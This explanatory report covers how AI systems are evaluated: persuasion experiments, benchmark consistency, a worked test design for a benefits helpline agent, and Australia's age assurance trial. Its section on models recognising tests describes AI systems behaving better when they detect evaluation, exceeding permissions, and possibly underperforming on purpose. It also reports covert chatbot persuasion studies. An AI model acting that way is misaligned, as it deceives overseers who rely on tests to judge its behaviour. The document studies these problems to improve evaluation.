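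In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

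| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

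The AI wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether AI is more persuasive than a champion debater therefore depends on whether speed counts as part of the skill. It would count for a political campaign that sends text messages, which could use the AI at full speed, but someone who wants to know whether AI makes better arguments would prefer the restricted comparison.

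The fourth experiment measured real donations. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more reliable, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The result may not apply to larger sums, or to canvassers working face to face.

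When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating.

A November 2026 field experiment tested chatbot persuasion during everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

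Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were about equal in size, the covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its rough upper bound would be 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation, ignoring any gain in precision from knowing people's earlier views.

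The covert chatbot could influence people's views on a policy only when the subject came up. Suppose a conversation about the policy moves people by 10 points, but only one user in ten raises it. The average effect across all users is then one point, although the chatbot is just as persuasive in the conversations that do cover the policy. The field experiment's result therefore depended on both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss the subject.

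The question "how persuasive is AI?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies a protocol, including whether people agree to a persuasive conversation, what the AI may do, whom it competes with, and what the tester measures and when. Results can also be in different units. Hackenburg and colleagues' points are average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, while the 21 points in the field experiment are a change in the percentage of people who would answer yes, so these two numbers don't show that the second AI was more persuasive.

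Other studies show that results depend on the model's instructions and the outcome measured. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but none when it only gave information. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the debating study, examined whether changing people's opinions also changes what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two effects can be unrelated, so a test of opinions can't replace a test of votes or donations.

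Kalla also worked on both kinds of study. In March, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Eight months later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations.

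That conclusion is reasonable for chatbots that respond only when asked. It is weaker for campaigns that start conversations by text message, or for a chatbot that steers people towards a subject. The field experiment also covered only one policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong persuasion results in studies have not carried over to the real world. But covert persuasion is hard to observe, and a one-point shift could matter in a close election if a chatbot had tens of millions of users.

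### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A score of 97% can therefore come from a model that always gets the same 97 of 100 questions right and always fails the other three, or from one that has a 97% chance of success on every question each time.

| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97% | 97% |
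| Right on all four of four tries | 97% | 88.5% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97% | almost 100% |

A company could test the first model to find the tasks it does badly and avoid using it for them. That wouldn't work for the second model, but the company could catch many of its mistakes by running each task several times and comparing the answers. If a job has 20 steps and the second model has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it completes the job without an error about 54% of the time.

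In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on their benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

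The same five models got at least one of four tries right in every group of questions, so their failures were mostly random. The difference between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

These figures do not measure the failure rate on everyday tasks. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to a human. Models should do better on easy questions that nobody selected for difficulty. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a business that uses a model only for text may see fewer failures. The benchmark shows that a model with a high single-try score can still be inconsistent, but a business would have to repeat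 its own tasks to find out how inconsistent the model is on them.

### Scores that are too low

A test can also underestimate what a model will do in use. Users may improve the model's performance by giving it better instructions, more time or access to tools. As noted above, the UK AI Security Institute thought its set-up slightly underestimated open-weight models at hacking. A result from a weak set-up is a poor basis for ruling out a danger, because attackers have a strong incentive to find a better set-up.

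Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model refuses to answer a question about dangerous biology, a simple score counts this as a failure, although the model may be able to answer and someone may later find a way around the refusal. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes, according to the system card (a developer's technical report on a model) for its GPT-6 Astra. The resulting score is an upper bound on the model's ability, so a model that refuses more often can appear more capable. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong that quotes the card, suggests that this adjustment accounts for most of the few large improvements over the previous model.

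The user's own knowledge may matter too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were. The Oxford result therefore does not apply to every user and every illness. The students knew more medicine than the public in the Oxford trial, and some of their cases were more obscure, so it is unclear which difference made the model so much more useful.

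Tests that compare AI with humans can be unfair to the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped the human persuaders from pasting in text, to keep them from using AI. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers and reply much faster. Since speed accounted for much of the AI's lead, its advantage over a well-organised campaign may be smaller than the study found.

### Models that recognise a test

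Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that, according to its system card, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed such signs. A year later, the news site Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research had found them in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when set to reason at length.

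A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when testers want to measure how it behaves rather than what it can do. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a hard equation, although the model could deliberately do worse. It can much more easily follow its instructions during a test and ignore them elsewhere.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers will observe a rate of about 2.4% if it recognises 41% of tests, and 0.2% if it recognises 95%. Running more tests of the same kind would not fix this underestimate, and testers can't easily adjust for it, because a model might recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

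OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In the test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, went beyond its target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

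A fall from 48% to zero is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, and it may reflect a real improvement. But any upper bound from the clean run would apply only to situations like those in the test. It would not cover ordinary use if the model behaved better because the prompts looked like a test.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the results together with its findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The card also reports how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, which gives readers some idea of how far to trust the other scores.

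## How to design an AI evaluation that both sides can accept

People sometimes reject a sound study and trust a poor one. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark et al., 2002) distinguishes three qualities people attribute to technical information. Salience is its relevance to a decision somebody has to make. Credibility is whether people think it meets scientific and technical standards. Legitimacy is whether they think the process was unbiased and took their interests and values into account.

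A study's credibility can differ from its validity because most people can't check the study themselves, so they judge it by who took part and how independent the process looked. They may therefore believe a biased test from a laboratory they respect and dismiss a good test from one they distrust.

A study can also fail because it lacks just one of the three qualities. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it did not address the questions they had to decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility, but participants from developing countries still questioned its early work because it included so few of their scientists.

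Improving one quality can damage another. Keeping testers away from officials protects credibility, but the testers may then answer the wrong question. Including more interested parties can make a study fairer but also make it look political. The evidence for this comes from case studies of water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. The team's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes only that efforts are more likely to be effective when they attend to all three qualities together. Nobody appears to have tested whether doing so makes people accept an AI evaluation.

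### A pass mark for an AI agent on a benefits helpline

Suppose a government agency wants an AI agent to replace the staff who answer calls about welfare benefits, and a regulator must decide whether to allow it. Callers ask whether they qualify, why a payment has changed, and which documents to send and by when. Claimants are the affected group, because a wrong answer may cost them their rent money.

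The regulator starts by publishing a decision rule. It defines a serious error as a statement or omission that would cost the caller money or a deadline if they acted on it. The agent passes if the test shows, with 95% confidence, two things:

- Over the normal mix of calls, it makes fewer serious errors than staff.
- On difficult calls, its rate of serious errors is no more than five percentage points above that of staff.

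An unclear result counts as a failure, which puts the burden of proof on the agency and the vendor. Claimants and the vendor can dispute this rule before anyone knows whom it would benefit.

Agreeing on a decision rule before the test may take months of argument about numbers. A fixed rule may also miss a harm that nobody foresaw, such as an agent that answers correctly but reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner. The regulator should therefore be free to refuse an agent that passes, if it publishes its reasons, but not to approve one that fails. The case for fixing the rule early rests on earlier disputes, not on experiments. British police would have found it harder to reverse their change to the face recognition threshold if they had first said how many lost leads were acceptable. CAISI committed in advance to a set of benchmarks, but not to what any score would mean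 for a decision.

Claimants should help decide what counts as a serious error, because they may care about things that officials overlook, such as getting the same answer on two different days or being able to reach a person. There is some evidence that opposing parties can agree on measures. The captioning companies and consumer groups that MITRE brought together unanimously backed a common test method, though it took them 16 months.

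Organised interests could also capture this stage. A union wants to protect jobs, a vendor wants a contract, and an advice charity may depend on the agency for funding. The regulator can reduce the risk by picking claimants at random from its records, paying them for their time, and making every organisation declare its interests. It can't remove the risk, because claimants new to the subject will rely on whoever briefs them. Claimants should decide which errors matter most and leave the statistics to the testers.

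### How many calls the test needs

Suppose staff make a serious error in 10% of calls and the agent does so in 8%. The number of calls needed in each arm (one arm for the agent, one for staff) is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.842 again gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08,

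n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

This assumes independent calls. If each caller makes ten calls and the correlation between calls by the same person is 0.11, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.11, or about 2. The test then needs about 6,400 calls from 640 callers in each arm. Calls are also clustered by staff member. If 100 staff members took 64 calls each, a correlation of only 0.016 would produce the same design effect.

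With 80% power, an agent that really is two points better will still fail one time in five. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more calls. An agent exactly as good as the staff would almost always fail. A regulator willing to accept equal performance, perhaps because the agent is cheaper, could ask for proof that it is no more than two points worse. That takes about 3,500 calls in each arm before allowing for clustering, so the cost of testing matters very little in choosing between the two rules.

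The testers draw the calls from a year of recordings and sort them by type. Suppose 10% are difficult because the caller receives several benefits, speaks little English, has a speech impairment or is in crisis. The testers make difficult calls half of the test, then weight the results so that these calls count for 10%.

| | Share of real calls | Share of test | Agent's serious errors | Staff's serious errors |
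|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calls | 90% | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| Difficult calls | 10% | 50% | 35% | 28% |
| Test average, unweighted | | | 20% | 18% |
| Average for the real mix | | | 8% | 10% |

Without the weighting, the agent looks worse than staff, although it would make fewer serious errors on the real mix of calls. But the weighted average hides its results on difficult calls, where it is seven points worse than staff. The agent meets the first part of the rule but fails the second. The regulator might still allow it to take routine calls if somebody also tests how reliably the system recognises difficult calls and passes them to a person.

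Over-representing difficult calls makes the overall average less precise. With 6,400 calls in each arm, the power of the main comparison falls from 80% to about 70%, and restoring it takes about 8,000 calls per arm. But the larger share of difficult calls lets the test measure performance on them reliably. A sample of 6,400 in natural proportions would include only 640 difficult calls and would detect the seven-point gap only about half the time.

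This part of the design has the firmest support, because it follows from standard sampling theory. Its weak point is that the recordings leave out people who gave up waiting, and the mix of calls may shift when the law changes. If the testers publish the error rate for each type of call, anyone can recalculate the average for a different mix. The recordings also contain details of people's health and money, so somebody has to remove anything that identifies the caller.

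### One protocol and blind scoring

Because a recording can't answer follow-up questions, the testers turn each call into a written brief, and people who have claimed benefits themselves play the caller. The Oxford medical trial supports using people here, since its simulated patients did not have trouble with the same scenarios as real participants. The testers randomly assign callers to the agent or to staff, and give the agent and staff the same records, rules and time limits. If staff take 40 minutes to answer and the agent answers at once, the agent has a real advantage, but the testers should report it separately and not let it offset wrong advice.

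Benefits specialists write down the correct answer to each brief before testing begins. Two scorers then read each transcript without knowing whether the agent or a member of staff took the call, and a third settles disagreements. Medical researchers use blinding because people who know which treatment a patient received may judge the outcome differently. Scorers here would probably be biased in the same way, but an AI agent's style may give it away even when they are blinded. The scorers should therefore guess whether each transcript is from the agent or a member of staff, and the testers should publish how often the guesses are right. If 90% are right, the blinding has failed. A partial remedy is to ask callers afterwards what they would do next and to score their answers too.

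If scoring a transcript takes 20 minutes, having two people score each of 16,000 calls would take about 10,700 hours, or a year's work for nearly seven people.

Test items can also leak. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every brief when a caller reads it out. CAISI's held-out benchmarks have the same problem. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has started a programme that avoids this by testing models on hidden data in a closed environment, though it begins with image analysis. The regulator could require the vendor to install the agent on the regulator's own machines, but some vendors will refuse. Otherwise, it can write the briefs only after the vendor has submitted its final version, and use each brief once.

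### Review, publication and a model that has changed

Outside reviewers, including a statistician, a benefits lawyer and someone chosen by claimants, should see the plan while it can still be changed and the draft conclusions before release. The regulator then publishes the plan, the results for every type of call and the reviewers' comments. It publishes the briefs once they are no longer needed.

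Vendors will object that publication exposes commercial secrets. They can reasonably keep their code and instructions to the model private, but not their error rates, which are the reason for the test. Many may accept this, as the companies in NIST's face recognition tests do, but those companies can advertise a high ranking. A sole bidder for a benefits contract has less to gain from publication and may withdraw.

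Delay is a more serious problem, and it can harm claimants as well as vendors. Suppose the agency takes 100,000 calls a month and the agent would cut serious errors from 10% to 8% of calls. Each month of testing then means 2,000 serious errors that the agent would have prevented. Starting the review and recruitment while the vendor is still developing the agent would save some of that time.

If the process takes nine months, the vendor will probably have a newer model by the end. The approval should apply only to the version tested, and each update should get a smaller test. Suppose the tested version made serious errors in 5% of routine calls. A retest on 1,000 independent calls, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would catch a rise to 8% about 98% of the time, but a rise to 6% less than half the time. Several small declines could therefore go undetected, so testers should compare each version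 with the one originally approved, not just with its predecessor.

### Approval that the regulator can take back

The regulator first lets the agent take a tenth of routine calls for six months, and any caller can ask for a person. Each month, scorers check a random 500 of those calls. The regulator suspends the agent if more than 8% contain a serious error, the staff's rate on routine calls in the test. If the agent's true rate stays at 5%, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 2%. If the rate doubles to 10%, each month's sample has about a 92% chance of triggering suspension. One very serious event, such as disclosing a hidden address, should trigger suspension by itself.

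A benefits agency can record its calls with the caller's knowledge and check the answers against the claimant's file, whereas captioning companies with conditional approval could not keep the content of calls.

A withdrawal trigger is useless if the agency has dismissed everyone who could take the calls, so the agency would have to keep enough trained staff to resume the service within days. This reduces the saving that made the agent attractive. Ministers may well be tempted to drop this requirement first, even though the other safeguards lose much of their value without it.

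### Australia's age assurance trial

The Australian government paid for a study in 2024 and 2025 that had several features of this design. The government was preparing to ban children under 16 from having social media accounts, and it hired the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, to find out whether age assurance technology worked. Age assurance means checking whether somebody is old enough to use a service. A system may read a date of birth from a document, estimate age from a face, or infer it from other facts, such as a school year.

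*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) describes the company's protocol. The company ran software on stored images of faces, took the systems to 11 sites, most of them schools, with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants, and sent "mystery shoppers" to try them. It also reviewed privacy policies, interviewed vendors and compared their claims with what it observed. The trial covered 48 vendors.

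The sample exceeded 1,067, the company's target for a margin of error of three points. The company's printed formula leaves out a factor of 0.25 and would give about 4,270, but 1,067 is the standard figure. The calculation assumes a random sample of individuals. If people at the same site were slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be almost seven and the margin of error about seven points.

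The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) begins with the finding that age assurance "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively". In the mystery shopper tests, systems that check a date of birth were 97.05% accurate on average. The best systems for estimating age from a face had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The report gives two different totals for the face images tested, 27,457 and 28,514.

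Whether an error of 1.4 years is good enough depends on the rule. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a system with that error would let through about 28% of people who have just turned 15 when the limit is 16. If the operator instead accepted only people whom the software judged to be 19 or over, about 1% of those 15-year-olds would get through, but the system would turn away 87% of people who have just turned 17, who would have to prove their age another way. The company acknowledged this trade-off but declined to say what accuracy was acceptable, calling that a policy question, so "effectively" had no agreed meaning.

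The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* described the technology as "effective in protecting young Australians" from harmful content. But the trial measured how well systems judged age, not whether they reduced harm to children.

Several groups with different interests disputed the work:

- An industry group complained midway through, according to Biometric Update's *Group repping Big Tech lodged complaint about Australia’s age assurance trial*.
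- Tim Levy, who runs a company that sells child safety technology, resigned from the trial's advisory board. Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole* reports that he saw a disconnect between the early results and the findings.
- John Pane, chair of a digital rights group, resigned in August 2025. In Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* (2025), he objected that nobody can establish privacy compliance by reading a company's privacy policy.

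Pane's description is incomplete, because the testers also compared the policies with how the systems behaved. But the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), had reached a similar conclusion about the claims. Documents released under freedom of information law show that OAIC warned the testers in April 2025 not to imply that products complied with privacy law when nobody had analysed whether they did. It found that the next draft still overstated the privacy evaluation. The final report partly addresses this concern by stating that it is not a check of legal compliance. But its first finding still uses the word "privately", even though the report says elsewhere that a minority of companies were retaining full identity documents or biometric data on every user.

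The two sides also disagree about the trial's scope. The protocol included attempts to fool the systems with still photographs, disguises and altered images, but excluded full security testing. Yet Electronic Frontiers Australia complained in 2026 that the trial had left out how easily people could get around the checks, and Biometric Update's *In Australia, platforms skirt age laws, but the problem isn’t age assurance* defended the trial on the grounds that this was out of scope.

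### Why openness did not settle the dispute

The Age Assurance Technology Trial was unusually open. Its website has the protocols, risk register, board minutes and a dataset. The 20-member advisory board included Meta, Snap, child safety groups and academics, and its comments led to more realistic attempts to fool the systems. An outside professor, Toby Walsh, reviewed the plan.

These arrangements gave people information and a hearing, but little control over the conclusions. The board could only advise, and Pane was its only member from a digital rights organisation. Vendors had more power, because the Age Check Certification Scheme published each vendor's test report only after the vendor had agreed with its findings. Letting a company correct facts is fair, but requiring its agreement lets it delay an unfavourable result. Walsh praised the proposal in a published statement and wrote that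 the trial "looks set to deliver high quality results". The main report presents this statement under the heading of independent validation, although the statement does not assess any results.

The tester's business was another reason for distrust. The company certifies age checks, so it stands to gain if governments require them, and its report recommended a formal certification scheme as the next step. No evidence shows that this interest affected the measurements, and the trial had an ethics committee and an impartiality panel. But a government that expects a dispute could choose a tester with no stake in the market.

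The benefits design would have avoided some of these problems. Setting an error limit for 15-year-olds beforehand would have defined "effective", and reviewers of the draft conclusions could have removed "privately". The trial also shows that the design needs two more rules: vendors may correct facts but not approve findings, and board members who disagree may publish a short dissent beside the summary, where journalists will see it.

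A better test could have led both sides to accept the same error rates, but some opponents would still have objected to the ban. Electronic Frontiers Australia called it "bad policy, bad law" and wants the government to regulate how platforms operate instead of excluding children. Parliament passed the minimum age law before the trial reported, so the trial's results could not have influenced that decision.

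### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent, and it is stronger on measurement than on decisions. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for making language model tests valid, transparent and reproducible. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the draft but asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed to research on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters on a helpline because a system that answers a test call correctly may not give the same answer the next day.

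A second document, from NIST, applies a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. After planning the test with an assumed design effect of 2, the helpline testers could use the same approach on their data to estimate the effect of repeated callers.

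NIST's draft of August 2026 comes closest to the worked design. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out four stages for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, rather than using a one-size-fits-all test. NIST invited comments from everyone with an interest, and gave business decision-makers, procurement specialists, researchers and technical staff as examples of people who use evaluation reports. It did not list claimants or other people affected by the decision.

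NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies that includes the UK and the European Union, published a document on best practice in July. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, and it leaves the special problems of testing agents to other publications. These limits are sensible for a technical manual, but a regulator would have to look elsewhere for help setting a pass mark.

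The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, and requires testing against measures and thresholds defined in advance. However, the provider normally chooses the thresholds and assesses its own compliance. An AI helpline agent that only explains the rules might also fall outside the high-risk category, even though a wrong explanation can stop somebody from claiming benefits.

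The UK has no equivalent general law. Central government departments must publish a record of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public, but the standard for those records sets no pass mark. British practice is more developed for police face recognition, where an outside laboratory runs the tests and official guidance suggests a maximum rate of false alerts. Neither the EU's rules nor the UK's would require an agency to show that an AI agent gives better advice than the staff it replaces.
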